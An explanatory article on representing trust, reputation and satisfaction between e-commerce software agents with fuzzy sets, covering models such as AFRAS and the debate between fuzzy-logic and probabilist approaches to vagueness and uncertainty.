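# Fuzzy sets for representing trust, reputation and satisfied expectations between agents

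## The basic ideas of trust, reputation and fuzzy sets

Computational trust is the study of how software agents (programs that act on their own and choose whom to deal with) can judge which other agents to rely on. One branch represents these judgements as fuzzy sets, which are categories that things can belong to fully, partly or not at all. This branch developed around 2000 alongside electronic commerce, and its usual example is a shopping program.

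### Trust and reputation between agents

Suppose such a program buys printer cartridges for a small office. Three sellers offer the same cartridge at about the same price. The buyer has ordered from seller A twice; both cartridges worked, but one came two days after the promised date. It has never ordered from seller B, but two other buying agents have, and describe B as "fairly reliable". It knows nothing about seller C. In *Comparing predictions of SPORAS vs. a Fuzzy Reputation System*, Carbo, Molina and Davila divide an electronic purchase into six steps, from noticing a need to evaluating the result, and place the trust problem in the third step, choosing a merchant.

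The two orders from A are the buyer's direct experience. The agents that report on B are witnesses, which pass on their own experience of a third agent. Satisfaction is the buyer's judgement, after an order arrives, of how far the outcome met its expectations. Trust is the buyer's own estimate of how well a seller will do what the buyer expects. Reputation is an estimate based wholly or partly on what others report, so the buyer can judge B only by reputation.

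Satisfaction is a matter of degree. In their survey *Trust in multi-agent systems*, Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) point out that a slightly late delivery is poor cooperation rather than cheating, so how trustworthy a seller looks depends on how satisfied the buyer was. An order can also go well in one respect and badly in another, such as when it arrives promptly but costs more than the buyer planned.

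Trust and reputation matter in an open system, which agents can enter and leave as they like. They would matter little if one company had written all the programs, or if somebody vouched for every seller. Ramchurn et al. describe a seller that ships poor goods, leaves as soon as the buyer has paid, and returns under a new identity with a clean record. The agents also serve different owners with different aims, and limited computing power and bandwidth keep any of them from finding out everything about the others.

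*Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) compares three kinds of protection for agents. Cryptography and certificates can prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not that the goods will work. A central authority can punish forbidden acts, but whether a delivery was good depends on what the buyer wanted. That leaves social control, in which agents keep their own records and stop dealing with those that let them down. The paper treats these protections as complementary. Private records, for example, work only if something ties an agent to its past, because otherwise a seller can escape a bad record by changing its name. *An extension of a fuzzy reputation agent trust model (AFRAS)* (Carbo and Molina-Lopez, 2010) similarly distinguishes "designed" trust, where a central body certifies agents against agreed criteria,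 from "emergent" trust, which grows out of repeated dealings and communication among the agents themselves. Its fuzzy model represents emergent trust.

Authors define trust and reputation differently. Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other party will keep its word, or return a favour, even though it could gain by defecting. Griffiths, Chao and Younas, in *Fuzzy Trust for Peer-to-Peer Systems*, reserve "trust" for one agent's private assessment and "reputation" for a group's assessment. Carbo and colleagues compute reputation from both direct dealings and recommendations, and an agent trusts another once that reputation passes a threshold, which makes trust closer to a decision than to an estimate.

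The surveys disagree as well. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir report a scheme by Balke and colleagues that classifies every model with witnesses as a reputation model and every model without them as a trust model. They call the scheme "very questionable" and tie trust to the decision to rely on someone. A model's label is therefore a poor guide to what it contains. For instance, no agent made recommendations in the 2002 experiments of Carbo and colleagues, so what they call reputation there rests on direct experience alone.

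### Fuzzy sets

Carbo and colleagues used fuzzy sets because people's impressions of how well a merchant suited them are often vague. The mathematics goes back to *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965), which starts from classes that have no exact test of membership. Dogs clearly belong to the class of animals and rocks clearly do not, but Zadeh thought the status of starfish and bacteria ambiguous. A fuzzy set $A$ over a collection of things $X$ has a membership function $f_A$, which assigns to each $x$ in $X$ a number between 0 and 1, the grade of membership of $x$ in $A$. An ordinary set is the special case in which the only grades are 0 and 1.

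Zadeh's sample grades for the fuzzy set of numbers much greater than 1 were 0 for the number 1, 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a description "precise, albeit subjective". Another person might choose different grades, but each choice gives every number a definite grade. He also held that the idea is not at all statistical, because the imprecision comes from the lack of a sharp criterion and not from chance. In a later commentary, Zadeh informally described a fuzzy set as "a class with unsharp boundaries".

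The buyer's deliveries make a convenient case. Let $x$ be the number of days from the promised date to the delivery, negative if the parcel comes ahead of time. The buyer's owner draws three curves above a line of days:

- "Early" stands at 1 for anything three or more days ahead of the promised date, then slopes down to 0 at one day ahead.
- "On time" leaves 0 at two days ahead, climbs in a straight line to 1 at one day ahead, stays there until one day after the promised date, and slopes down to 0 at three days after.
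- "Late" stays at 0 until one day after the promised date, then climbs slowly to 1 at five days after and remains there.

Seller A's slow parcel came at $x = 2$. That point is halfway down the far slope of "on time" and a quarter of the way up the slope of "late", so the parcel was on time to degree 0.5 and late to degree 0.25. It was early to degree 0. These degrees add up to 0.75. They need not add up to 1, because the arrival time is known and the degrees are not probabilities. Griffiths and colleagues give a similar example of a 35-year-old who is young to degree 0.8 and old to degree 0.1.

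"On time" is a trapezoidal fuzzy set, the shape that Carbo and colleagues use throughout. Four numbers $(a, b, c, d)$ define the set. Membership starts to rise at $a$, reaches 1 at $b$, starts to fall at $c$ and returns to 0 at $d$.

$$
\mu(x) = \begin{cases}
0 & x \le a \ \text{ or } \ x \ge d \\
(x-a)/(b-a) & a < x < b \\
1 & b \le x \le c \\
(d-x)/(d-c) & c < x < d
\end{cases}
$$

With $(-2, -1, 1, 3)$ and $x = 2$, the last line gives $(3-2)/(3-1) = 0.5$, as before. If $b$ and $c$ are equal, the flat top shrinks to a point and the trapezoid becomes a triangle. If all four numbers are equal, the trapezoid becomes a crisp value, a single ordinary number.

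The cut of a fuzzy set at level $\alpha$ is the ordinary set of all values whose membership is at least $\alpha$. For a trapezoid it runs from $a + \alpha(b-a)$ to $d - \alpha(d-c)$, so the cut of "on time" at 0.5 runs from one and a half days before the promised date to two days after it. Seller A's parcel only just falls inside this cut. Zadeh defined a fuzzy set as convex if all its cuts at levels above 0 are convex, which on a line means that none of them has a gap. Every trapezoid is convex, but the fuzzy set "early or late" is not, because its cuts leave out the days in the middle, so no trapezoid can describe it. A model that stores only trapezoids therefore cannot directly record that a seller is sometimes excellent and sometimes very bad but never in between.

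An agent needs "and", "or" and "not" to combine judgements. Suppose a parcel was on time to degree 0.5 and well packed to degree 0.8. Zadeh's intersection takes the smaller grade, so the parcel was "on time and well packed" to degree 0.5. His union takes the larger, so it was "on time or well packed" to degree 0.8. His complement subtracts the grade from 1, so it was "not on time" to degree 0.5.

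He also gave an alternative pair, in which "and" is the product of the grades, here $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and "or" is their sum less their product, here $0.5 + 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.9$. The two pairs agree whenever every grade is 0 or 1 and can differ otherwise. If the grade for packing rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the minimum would stay at 0.5 but the product would rise to 0.45. A designer will therefore use the minimum if the weakest aspect of an order should determine the result, and the product if every aspect should count.

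A buyer eventually has to rank its sellers, and single numbers are easier to rank than fuzzy sets. Defuzzification reduces a fuzzy set to one number. Griffiths and colleagues use the centre of area, the point at which the set's shape would balance if cut out of card. For "on time", the left slope has area 0.5, the flat middle 2 and the right slope 1, which puts the centre of area about 0.29 days, or seven hours, after the promised date. When Carbo and colleagues measure how far a prediction missed, they instead use the midpoint of the flat top, which for "on time" is exactly 0. The two numbers differ because the centre of area takes the slopes into account, and the slope towards lateness is longer.

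### What "fuzzy" trust can mean

Models described as "fuzzy" store quite different things. AFRAS (A Fuzzy Reputation Agent System), which Carbo and colleagues built, stores each reputation as a fuzzy set. For each seller, the buyer keeps the four numbers that define a trapezoid on a scale from 0 to 100. Carbo and Molina-Lopez interpret a wide trapezoid as an uncertain reputation and a narrow one as a reliable reputation. For example, a seller at $(55, 58, 62, 65)$ and another at $(30, 50, 70, 90)$ both have their centre of area at 60, but the buyer knows much better what to expect from the first. A model that stored only the 60 would lose this difference. When Carbo and Molina-Lopez entered AFRAS in a competition whose rules let agents exchange only single numbers, they had to convert each incoming number into a very thin triangle before the model could use it.

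This use differs somewhat from Zadeh's starfish example, where the fuzziness comes from the vague meaning of a word. Here, the width of the trapezoid represents what the buyer does not know about the seller, or how much the seller's behaviour varies.

In the model of Griffiths and colleagues, the fuzziness is in the words used to describe trust, and everything an agent remembers about a seller is crisp. The agent counts how often another agent met its expectations and how often it did not, then turns the counts into an exact score between −1 and 1. Griffiths and colleagues say that this score is not uncertain in itself. It is described with linguistic labels, which are words whose meanings are defined by membership functions. A score of 0.25, for example, belongs partly to "positive small" and partly to "positive medium". Rules then lead from these labels to others such as "trust" and "untrust"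 (their term for trust that is positive but too weak to act on), and defuzzification turns the result back into a number, which is 0.22 in their worked example.

Elsewhere a fuzzy trust value is a single number between 0 and 1, say 0.7, which the designer reads as the degree to which the sentence "this seller is trustworthy" is true. Zadeh allowed for this reading in a footnote, noting that treating grades of membership as truth values gives a logic with a continuum of values between false and true. A truth degree of 0.7 looks the same as a probability of 0.7, but it has a different meaning and combines differently with other values. If "and" is defined as the minimum, truth degrees of 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.5, whereas two independent events with those probabilities occur together with probability 0.35.

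Evidence for one use of fuzzy sets does not necessarily support another. If trapezoidal fuzzy sets help an agent because they preserve width, that result does not support a model that stores only a single truth degree. Similarly, a system that applies good rules to linguistic labels may work well because of the rules rather than the fuzzy sets.

### From numerical trust to the first fuzzy models

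*Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994), a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, represents trust between artificial agents as a number from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1 because it would mean blind trust, in which an agent no longer considers the other party at all, and he did not regard this as trust. An agent cooperates when its trust in the other, for the situation at hand, exceeds a threshold. The model uses only an agent's direct experience, not reports from witnesses.

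Marsh considered describing trust in words because he worried that one agent's trust of 50% might strike another as very high. He sketched a table of twelve labels, from "complete distrust" to "blind trust", which he described as "a kind of fuzzy logic of trust". He kept the numbers because, he argued, agents could still disagree about what "high trust" means, and labels hide small differences, since two agents in the same band look equally trustworthy even if one is slightly better. His bands had hard edges, so they were not fuzzy sets in Zadeh's sense. For example, a trust of 0.74 counted as "high medium trust" and 0.76 as "high trust". Overlapping labels with degrees of membership would have answered much of his second objection, because two values on the same slope of a membership function get different grades.

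Fuzzy methods entered the study of trust through electronic commerce. Daniel Manchala, who worked at Xerox, published *Trust Metrics, Models and Protocols for Electronic Commerce Transactions* (1998) and *E-commerce trust metrics and models* (2000). He considered a market in which anonymous buyers and vendors deal across legal and territorial borders, and sought a "quantifiable trust" that could help verify a transaction. He used word labels to describe factors such as the cost of the transaction and the customer's history, then combined them to decide how much checking a transaction needed.

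The first fuzzy reputation models for agents followed in 2001. Carbo Rubiera, Molina López and Dávila Muro (2001), who later published as Carbo, Molina and Davila, had each agent build a fuzzy reputation of the others from its own experience and from references. They hoped this would bring dealings between agents closer to the way people think. Other groups had already represented reputation with Bayesian networks, numerical ranges and plain word categories. In 2002 the three compared AFRAS with SPORAS, a well-known crisp reputation mechanism. *Trust Management Through Fuzzy Reputation* (2003) presented operations on fuzzy sets for updating a merchant's reputation.

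Also in 2003, Ramchurn, Jennings and colleagues, a group from Southampton and Barcelona, studied contracts that agents can break. Their paper, *A Computational Trust Model for Multi-Agent Interactions based on Confidence and Reputation*, combined an agent's confidence, which comes from its own dealings, with reputation, and used fuzzy sets to evaluate past interactions and guide new contracts. A journal version, *Devising a Trust Model for Multi-Agent Interactions Using Confidence and Reputation*, appeared in 2004. In 2006, Griffiths and colleagues wrote that the fuzzy models they knew of all treated trust as a step towards reputation, and they designed theirs for an agent that consults no witnesses.

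## Why treat trust as a matter of degree, and what critics answer

### Vagueness and uncertainty

The number 0.5 can describe two very different couriers, as a degree of punctuality for one and a probability of punctuality for the other. Suppose a buyer counts a delivery as punctual to degree 1 if it comes within ten minutes of the promised time and to degree 0 if it comes thirty or more minutes late, with the degree falling linearly in between. Courier P arrives exactly twenty minutes late every day, so each of its deliveries is punctual to degree 0.5. Courier Q arrives exactly on time on half of all days and two hours late on the other half, at random. Each of Q's deliveries is therefore punctual to degree 1 or 0, and the probability that tomorrow's will be punctual is 0.5.

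The buyer knows P's timetable perfectly but still cannot answer "is P punctual?" with a plain yes or no, because the category "punctual" has no sharp boundary. This is vagueness. The problem with Q is uncertainty, since nobody would call a two-hour delay punctual, but the buyer doesn't know whether tomorrow will be one of Q's late days. The difference matters when choosing a courier. An office that can wait half an hour should always hire P. An office that locks its doors five minutes after the promised time would never receive a parcel from P, but would receive one from Q every other day.

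Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013) make the same distinction in *Fuzzy Logic and Probability*, a paper from the 1990s since reissued online. In their account, fuzzy logic deals with propositions that can be more or less true, while probability measures how strongly somebody believes propositions that are either true or false.

Dubois, Esteva and colleagues, in *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*, offer a quick test for whether a property comes in degrees by putting "very" in front of it. "Very punctual" and "very reliable" make sense, but "very delivered" does not. They list gradual properties as only one of six sources of borderline cases. In the other five, the property has a sharp boundary, but, for example, the boundary may be unknown, speakers may disagree about it, or facts about the object may be missing. They blame part of the long dispute over fuzzy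 logic on people who judge a proposal for one of these situations as if it were meant for another.

We also need to distinguish uncertainty due to unpredictability from uncertainty due to lack of evidence. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (Dubois and Prade, 2013), another reissued paper from the late 1980s, compares a coin that nobody has examined with one that has landed heads in half of a million tosses. The next toss is equally hard to predict for both, but there is far more evidence about the second coin. More tosses would help with the first coin but hardly at all with the second. Courier Q is like the second coin, while a courier R that nobody has ever used is like the first. Giving both a bare probability of 0.5 would hide this difference. Dubois and Prade therefore attach two numbers to a claim, one for its support and one for the support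 for its denial. "Punctual tomorrow" gets 0.5 and 0.5 for Q, but 0 and 0 for R.

### The reasons that model builders gave

Carbo and colleagues gave three reasons for storing a reputation as a fuzzy set. The first is the vagueness already mentioned, which they attribute to users setting their own expectations of a merchant. But a user's own expectation can be precise, such as delivery by noon on Friday. A fuzzy set is useful because most people have vaguer expectations, such as wanting their parcels "reasonably soon".

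Their second reason is that nobody can trace every agent in an open system, so each agent's information is incomplete. This is ignorance, as with courier R, because further observation would fill the gap. The third is that agents in a competitive market cannot assume goodwill, so what they hear is uncertain. A witness either invented a bad delivery or did not, and the buyer does not know which. Both reasons would apply equally if every expectation had a sharp boundary, and a probabilistic model can account for both. In the 2002 simulations by Carbo and colleagues, each merchant's results also varied by chance, because the program drew every satisfaction value from a normal distribution.

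AFRAS decides whether to buy, ask for advice or answer a request by comparing reputations with limits that represent the owner's character. Carbo and colleagues also thought that owners would find exact limits hard to state and would dislike seeing such numbers in an agent's explanations, and that softer limits would prevent frequent changes of mind. This argument, too, is about vagueness, in this case in the owner's instructions. It is weaker at the moment of decision, because the agent must either buy or not, so some reputation still marks the point at which its behaviour switches.

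Ramchurn and colleagues gave a different reason in their 2004 model of breakable contracts. They called their measures of another agent's behaviour "not strictly probabilistic" because judging performance is partly subjective. There may be no precise definition of how bad a late delivery is, and a buyer's view of it may change with its preferences. Only the lack of a precise definition is vagueness. A change in preferences calls for an updated standard, which could still be crisp. Subjectivity alone is no argument against probability either, since Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of personal belief. The model separates probability from vagueness more clearly than the argument for it does. It uses a probability distribution over past results to estimate how far an agent is likely to depart from a contract, and uses fuzzy sets only to give meaning to "bad", "average" and "good".

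### Three readings of a membership degree

The reasons for treating trust as a matter of degree differ partly because a degree of membership can measure different things. Dubois and Prade name three readings in *New Trends and Open Problems in Fuzzy Logic and Approximate Reasoning* (1996): similarity, preference and uncertainty. They returned to the subject in *The three semantics of fuzzy sets* (1997).

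On the similarity reading, a degree tells how close something comes to a clear case. Ruspini (1991), in *On the Semantics of Fuzzy Logic*, built the main concepts of fuzzy logic on closeness between possible worlds. A simpler version, which Dubois and colleagues describe, starts from a set of typical values $A^\circ$ and a function $S(u,v)$ that gives the similarity of any two values, and defines

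$$
\mu_A(u) = \sup\{S(u,v) : v \in A^\circ\},
$$

which is the similarity of $u$ to the typical value nearest to it. If typical punctual deliveries come up to ten minutes late, and similarity falls steadily to 0 over a gap of twenty minutes, courier P is ten minutes from the nearest typical case and gets 0.5.

On the preference reading, the degree is how acceptable a value is to someone who has to choose or judge. If a delivery twenty minutes late half satisfies the buyer, its degree is one half, regardless of how similar it is to any other delivery.

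On the uncertainty reading, the fuzzy set describes what an agent knows about a value that it cannot see, and a degree tells how possible each candidate is. This is the basis of possibility theory, which Zadeh introduced in 1978. The possibility $\Pi$ of a claim is the highest degree among the values that would make it true. Its necessity $N$, the degree to which the claim is certain, is 1 minus the possibility of its denial:

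$$
\Pi(A) = \sup\{\pi(x) : x \in A\}, \qquad N(A) = 1 - \Pi(\text{not } A).
$$

The two sellers from the earlier discussion of AFRAS have reputations $(30, 50, 70, 90)$ and $(55, 58, 62, 65)$. Suppose each trapezoid describes how well the seller's next order may go. For the first seller, a result of 80 or more is possible to degree 0.5, and a result of at least 40 is certain only to degree 0.5. For the second, a result of 80 or more is impossible, and a result of at least 40 is certain to degree 1. If the buyer knew nothing about a seller, every result would have possibility 1, and every claim that rules any result out would have necessity 0.

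Satisfaction is a judgement of an outcome the buyer has already seen, so a degree of satisfaction is best read as preference or as similarity to what the buyer expected. Trust is an estimate of what another agent will do next, so a degree of trust should be read as a measure of uncertainty. If "this seller is trustworthy to degree 0.7" measures resemblance to an ideal seller, it gives no information about the risk in the next order.

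Fuzzy trust models often use one scale for both vagueness and lack of knowledge. After every purchase, AFRAS blends a fuzzy satisfaction value into the seller's stored reputation, which is represented as a trapezoid. The trapezoid's width then comes partly from the vagueness of the buyer's judgments and partly from gaps in its knowledge of the seller. When an outcome falls outside what the reputation led the buyer to expect, AFRAS also flattens one side of the trapezoid, whether the seller is erratic or the buyer knew little about it.

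### The probabilist reply

Probability was not always the established approach to uncertainty in AI. David Heckerman recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that when he joined the AI programme at Stanford in the early 1980s, people told him that probability was a poor measure of uncertainty and that other numerical schemes were better. The field took about six years to accept probability. Peter Cheeseman published a defence of it in 1985 and described the rival theories as "at best unnecessary, and at worst misleading". The statistician Dennis Lindley also held that probability was enough.

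Cheeseman accepted that words are vague, but defined vagueness as uncertainty about meaning, which a probability distribution over possible meanings can represent. Membership in "young" at age $x$ then becomes a conditional probability, $P(\text{young} \mid x)$. For trust, the degree to which a delivery two days late belongs to "on time" is the probability that a speaker who knows the delay would call it on time. Coletti and Scozzafava (2004), in *Conditional Probability, fuzzy sets, and possibility*, developed this idea into a general interpretation of fuzzy sets, using conditional probability in the sense of Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability.

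This reading withstands the most familiar objection, that degrees of membership need not add up to 1. For a fixed label, $P(\text{label} \mid x)$ behaves like a likelihood as $x$ varies, so its values need not add up to 1 across $x$. The degrees of different labels at the same $x$ need not add up to 1 either, because a speaker asked about each label separately can accept both "on time" and "late" for the same parcel, or neither.

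It also gives an agent a way to use vague reports. Suppose the buyer's records suggest that a seller's parcels come on the promised day with probability 0.6, two days late with probability 0.3 and four days late with probability 0.1. A witness then describes the seller's last parcel as "on time". With the trapezoid $(-2,-1,1,3)$ from the earlier example, the chance that a speaker would use this phrase is 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three delays. The overall chance of hearing it is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.75$. By Bayes' rule, the parcel came on the promised day with probability $0.6/0.75 = 0.8$ and two days late with probability $0.15/0.75 = 0.2$. A buyer that took "on time" to end sharply at one day would have ruled out the two-day delay. *Inference with probabilistic and fuzzy information* (Coletti, 2013) describes the same approach, in which the prior usually comes from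 statistical data and the membership function serves as a subjective likelihood.

In their reply to Cheeseman, Dubois and Prade first objected to the notation $P(\text{young} \mid x)$, then accepted much of the substance. They argued that if "young" names an ordinary event, it corresponds to a fixed set of ages, so its probability can only be 0 or 1 once the age $x$ is known. A value in between shows that "young" is not an ordinary event. They accepted the notation in one case, where each speaker has a sharp meaning in mind but speakers differ. $P(\text{young} \mid x)$ is then the share of speakers who accept the word for age $x$.

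They then used Cheeseman's own definition to construct a fuzzy set. Let $m(A)$ be the probability that the set of values $A$ is the right meaning of the word. Membership is the total probability of the meanings that include $x$:

$$
\mu(x) = \sum_{A \,:\, x \in A} m(A).
$$

Suppose half of all buyers count a parcel as "on time" up to one day after the promised date, 30% up to two days and 20% up to three. A parcel two days late then belongs to "on time" to degree $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$, and a parcel three days late to degree 0.2. These meanings are nested, each inside the next, so the degrees and the probabilities determine each other. If some buyers also exclude early parcels, the meanings may overlap without being nested, and the fuzzy set becomes an approximation. The two camps differ much less on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

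The two sides differ more over ignorance. Bayes' rule requires a prior, and a buyer may have none for a new seller. Dubois and Prade argued that without a prior, Cheeseman's account of vagueness fits possibility theory better than probability. In their view, a buyer who hears "on time" should treat each delay as possible to the degree that it belongs to "on time". Probabilists usually spread the prior evenly over the alternatives, but the result then depends on which alternatives are listed. The probability that a new seller is honest is one half if the alternatives are "honest" and "dishonest", but one third if they are "honest", "careless" and "fraudulent".

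The most ambitious argument for probability comes from the physicist Richard Cox. Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel cited him in the debate printed with *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1994) for the claim that any way of reasoning with degrees between 0 and 1 other than probability leads to contradictions. Cox required that the credibility of "b and c" depend on the credibility of b and that of c given b, and that the credibility of "not b" depend only on that of b. Under some technical conditions, every measure that meets these two requirements is probability, possibly on a different scale.

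Dubois and Prade rejected the second requirement, which assumes that one number can describe both a claim and its denial. That assumption excludes the case of courier R, where neither has any support. Cox's result also concerns belief in claims that are true or false, so even if his requirements hold, it does not settle what a degree of truth should be.

Zadeh's answer was that the two theories do different jobs. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* he complained that probability theory lacks the means to express a sentence such as "it is very likely that Mary is young", in which both "likely" and "young" are fuzzy. In *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic* (2002) he repeated that the theories are complementary, and then went further, arguing that probability theory should rest on fuzzy logic. He had already combined the two by defining the probability of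 a fuzzy event as the expected degree of membership:

$$
P(A) = \int \mu_A(u)\, dP(u).
$$

The formula gives 0.5 for courier P, because every delivery is punctual to degree 0.5. It also gives 0.5 for courier Q, the average of 1 and 0. The formula combines vagueness and chance correctly, but an agent that stores only the result cannot tell the two couriers apart.

Hájek and colleagues joined the theories differently, by treating "probable" as a vague word. They pair each crisp claim, such as "the parcel will arrive by Friday", with a fuzzy one, "it is probable that the parcel will arrive by Friday", whose degree of truth is the probability of the crisp claim. They proved that their axioms for such statements hold exactly when the underlying numbers are probabilities. The scheme also distinguishes "probably on time and probably intact" from "probably both on time and intact", which are easy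 to confuse. If the parcel will be on time with probability 0.7 and intact with probability 0.5, the minimum rule makes the first statement true to degree 0.5, while the second can have any degree from 0.2 to 0.5, depending on how the two events are correlated.

Decision theorists still find the distinction useful. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) apply degrees of membership to the list of situations that a decision maker considers possible. A buyer that has never met a certain kind of fraud might give it a low degree on that list without deciding how likely it is. They note that one degree can be raised while everything else stays the same, whereas raising one probability forces others to fall to keep the total at 1. They acknowledge that a probabilist could use a distribution over possible lists, but set this aside because they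 want a theory for people who cannot form credible probabilities. Their degrees express uncertainty rather than vagueness, so they support Zadeh's mathematics more than his use of it for vague categories, such as whether a starfish counts as an animal.

### Computing compounds from degrees

Fuzzy logic usually computes the degree of a compound sentence only from the degrees of its parts, a property that Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera call truth-functionality in *Fuzzy Logic*. An agent can then store one number for each judgement and combine the numbers with little computation. The drawback arises when the parts are related, because the calculation ignores that relation.

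Let "reliable" be true of a seller to degree 0.5. Then "not reliable" also has degree 0.5, and the minimum rule gives "reliable and not reliable" 0.5 as well, although the sentence looks like a plain contradiction. The rule named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz avoids this. It defines

$$
x \text{ and } y = \max(0,\, x+y-1), \qquad x \text{ or } y = \min(1,\, x+y),
$$

so that the contradiction gets 0 and "reliable or not reliable" gets 1. The table adds the product rule and a third sentence that merely repeats itself.

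| Sentence, with "reliable" at 0.5 | Minimum and maximum | Product rule | Łukasiewicz rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| reliable and not reliable | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| reliable or not reliable | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| reliable and reliable | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first and last rows must match each other in every column because both sentences join two parts of degree 0.5, and a truth-functional rule uses only those two numbers. Ideally, the contradiction would get 0 and the repetition 0.5, but no single rule can give both. Dubois and colleagues make the general point that the law of non-contradiction, the law of excluded middle and the principle that repeating a statement leaves its degree unchanged cannot all hold together for fuzzy connectives.

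The Łukasiewicz rule's sensitivity to repetition is a serious drawback in a trust model. If the same fact reaches an agent under two names, say "prompt" and "quick to deliver", the rule counts it twice and lowers the result. The rule also gives unduly low scores when there are many criteria. A seller that scores 0.8 on each of five criteria gets $5 \times 0.8 - 4 = 0$, the same as a seller that scores 0 on all five. The minimum gives the first seller 0.8 and the product about 0.33. The Łukasiewicz "or" gives results that are too high. For example, a parcel that is prompt to degree 0.5 and well packed to degree 0.5 counts as fully "prompt or well packed".

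The philosopher Kit Fine published an alternative in 1975 that gives up truth-functionality. A vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and a sentence is "supertrue" if it is true under all of them. No seller falls on both sides of any line drawn for "reliable", so "reliable and not reliable" is false under every line. "Reliable" is true of the seller under some lines and false under others, which makes the seller a borderline case. If a sentence's score is the share of acceptable lines under which it is true, the contradiction gets 0 and the repetition still gets 0.5. However, an agent must then remember the lines, or at least how the sentences are related, as well as a number for each sentence.

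Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, used a theorem to argue against truth-functional degrees. He assumed the minimum, the maximum and the complement, and added that logically equivalent sentences must have equal degrees. One equivalence from ordinary logic then implies that any two sentences have either the same degree or degrees that add up to 1, so there can be at most two different degrees in total.

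For example, suppose a parcel was damaged to degree 0 and on time to degree 0.5, so it was also off schedule to degree 0.5. "It was not both damaged and off schedule" has degree $1 - \min(0, 0.5) = 1$. In ordinary logic this is equivalent to "it was on time, or it was undamaged and off schedule", but the second statement has degree $\max(0.5, \min(1, 0.5)) = 0.5$.

Dubois, Prade and Philippe Smets replied in the same debate that no serious author in the field had ever accepted Elkan's extra assumption. The equivalence he assumed depends on the law of excluded middle, which properties like "tall" do not obey. A man of 1.75 metres may be tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.5, even when everybody knows his height. Elkan had conceded that the collapse disappears if one allows only the equivalences that the fuzzy operations support, but thought that too little reasoning would remain. Bělohlávek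 and Klir (2007) later gave simpler proofs in *On Elkan's theorems*. Although the theorem does not refute a logic that explicitly drops the classical laws, it does mean that a designer cannot reword a fuzzy rule by ordinary logic and expect the same output.

Elkan's second argument is a more serious problem for fuzzy trust. When degrees express uncertainty, no fixed function can compute the degree of "A and B" from those of A and B. If a seller is on time with probability 0.5 and packs well with probability 0.5, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 0.5. It is 0 if the seller is on time only when it packs badly, and 0.5 if it is on time exactly when it packs well. Dubois, Prade and Smets agreed, and added that possibility theory has the same limit for "A and B", although the possibility of "A or B" can be computed from the possibilities of A and B.

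However, they disputed Elkan's example of a melon, in which the evidence that it is red inside has strength 0.5 and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. Elkan argued that the two signs support each other, so the evidence for a watermelon should exceed 0.5. They replied that a conjunction cannot be more probable than its less probable part. This is correct, but Elkan's concern still applies in another form. Seeing a green rind should raise the 0.5 for red flesh before anyone combines the numbers, and a rule that uses only the degrees cannot make that adjustment.

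DeSilva and Attikiouzel gave the most vivid example, in which a plane has crashed and nobody knows whether John Doe survived. If "alive" gets 0.5, the minimum rule also gives "both alive and dead" 0.5. But John Doe is one or the other, so the 0.5 measures ignorance, and the rules for partial truth do not apply to it. The same goes for a seller that may or may not be a fraud. For courier P, by contrast, "punctual and not punctual" to degree 0.5 is a tolerable description, like saying "it is and it isn't". Truth-functional rules are defensible for combining an agent's verdicts on an order it has seen, but not its predictions of future orders.

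### Where membership functions come from

All these calculations take the membership functions as given. The functions can come from surveys in which psychologists have asked groups of people whether a word applies to each of a series of values, and used the share of yes answers as the degree. *Selecting Uncertainty Calculi and Granularity* (2013), a reissued paper from the 1980s, took its membership functions for words about likelihood from published psychological experiments and stored each as four numbers, as AFRAS does with a trapezoid. But a survey describes a population, and a program that shops for one owner needs that owner's answer. When a parcel has a degree of 0.5, half the buyers may be sure that the word applies to it and the other half sure that it doesn't.

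Another method is to question one person at length. *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty* (2013, also a reissue) describes refining an ambiguous expression in dialogue with the person who used it until a single fuzzy number can represent it. This captures what that person means, but it takes time, and few owners would sit through it for every criterion.

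Most often the designer draws the curves. Ramchurn and colleagues offered theirs for "bad", "average" and "good" as examples. Designers can also fit the curves to data. Elkan reported this for industrial fuzzy controllers, where engineers or learning algorithms adjust the numbers until the machine performs well. Fitting gives good behaviour if the data are good, but the fitted curve for "reliable" may no longer match what anybody means by the word. The agent's explanations then lose the plain language that was one reason for using fuzzy sets.

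Critics have long found it odd to describe a vague word with exact numbers. Dubois and colleagues reply that the numbers mainly represent an order, in which one value is at least as good an example of the word as another. If so, an agent can't safely use them in every kind of calculation. Suppose one seller scores 0.9 for punctuality and 0.2 for packing, and another scores 0.6 for both. Their averages are 0.55 and 0.6, so the second seller ranks higher. Squaring every degree keeps the order of all the scores, but the averages become 0.425 and 0.36, and the first seller ranks higher. Comparing the sellers by their lowest score puts the second seller first both times. A model that averages degrees therefore needs numbers that mean more than an order, and the way they are elicited has to justify that extra meaning. Even using the lowest score requires assuming that 0.6 for punctuality and 0.6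 for packing represent the same level of satisfaction.

How much the exact numbers matter is partly an empirical question. B. Chandrasekaran, another participant in the debate over Elkan's article, recalled an experiment on Mycin, a medical expert system that attached a numerical certainty to each of its rules. Two researchers replaced the fine gradations with coarse ones, and the program solved the same cases as well as before. Chandrasekaran concluded that Mycin's performance came from its medical knowledge, and that many other ways of handling uncertainty would have worked. A trust model with plenty of evidence about clearly good and clearly bad sellers may be equally insensitive to its curves. For sellers near the borderline, however, a small change in a curve can reverse the choice.

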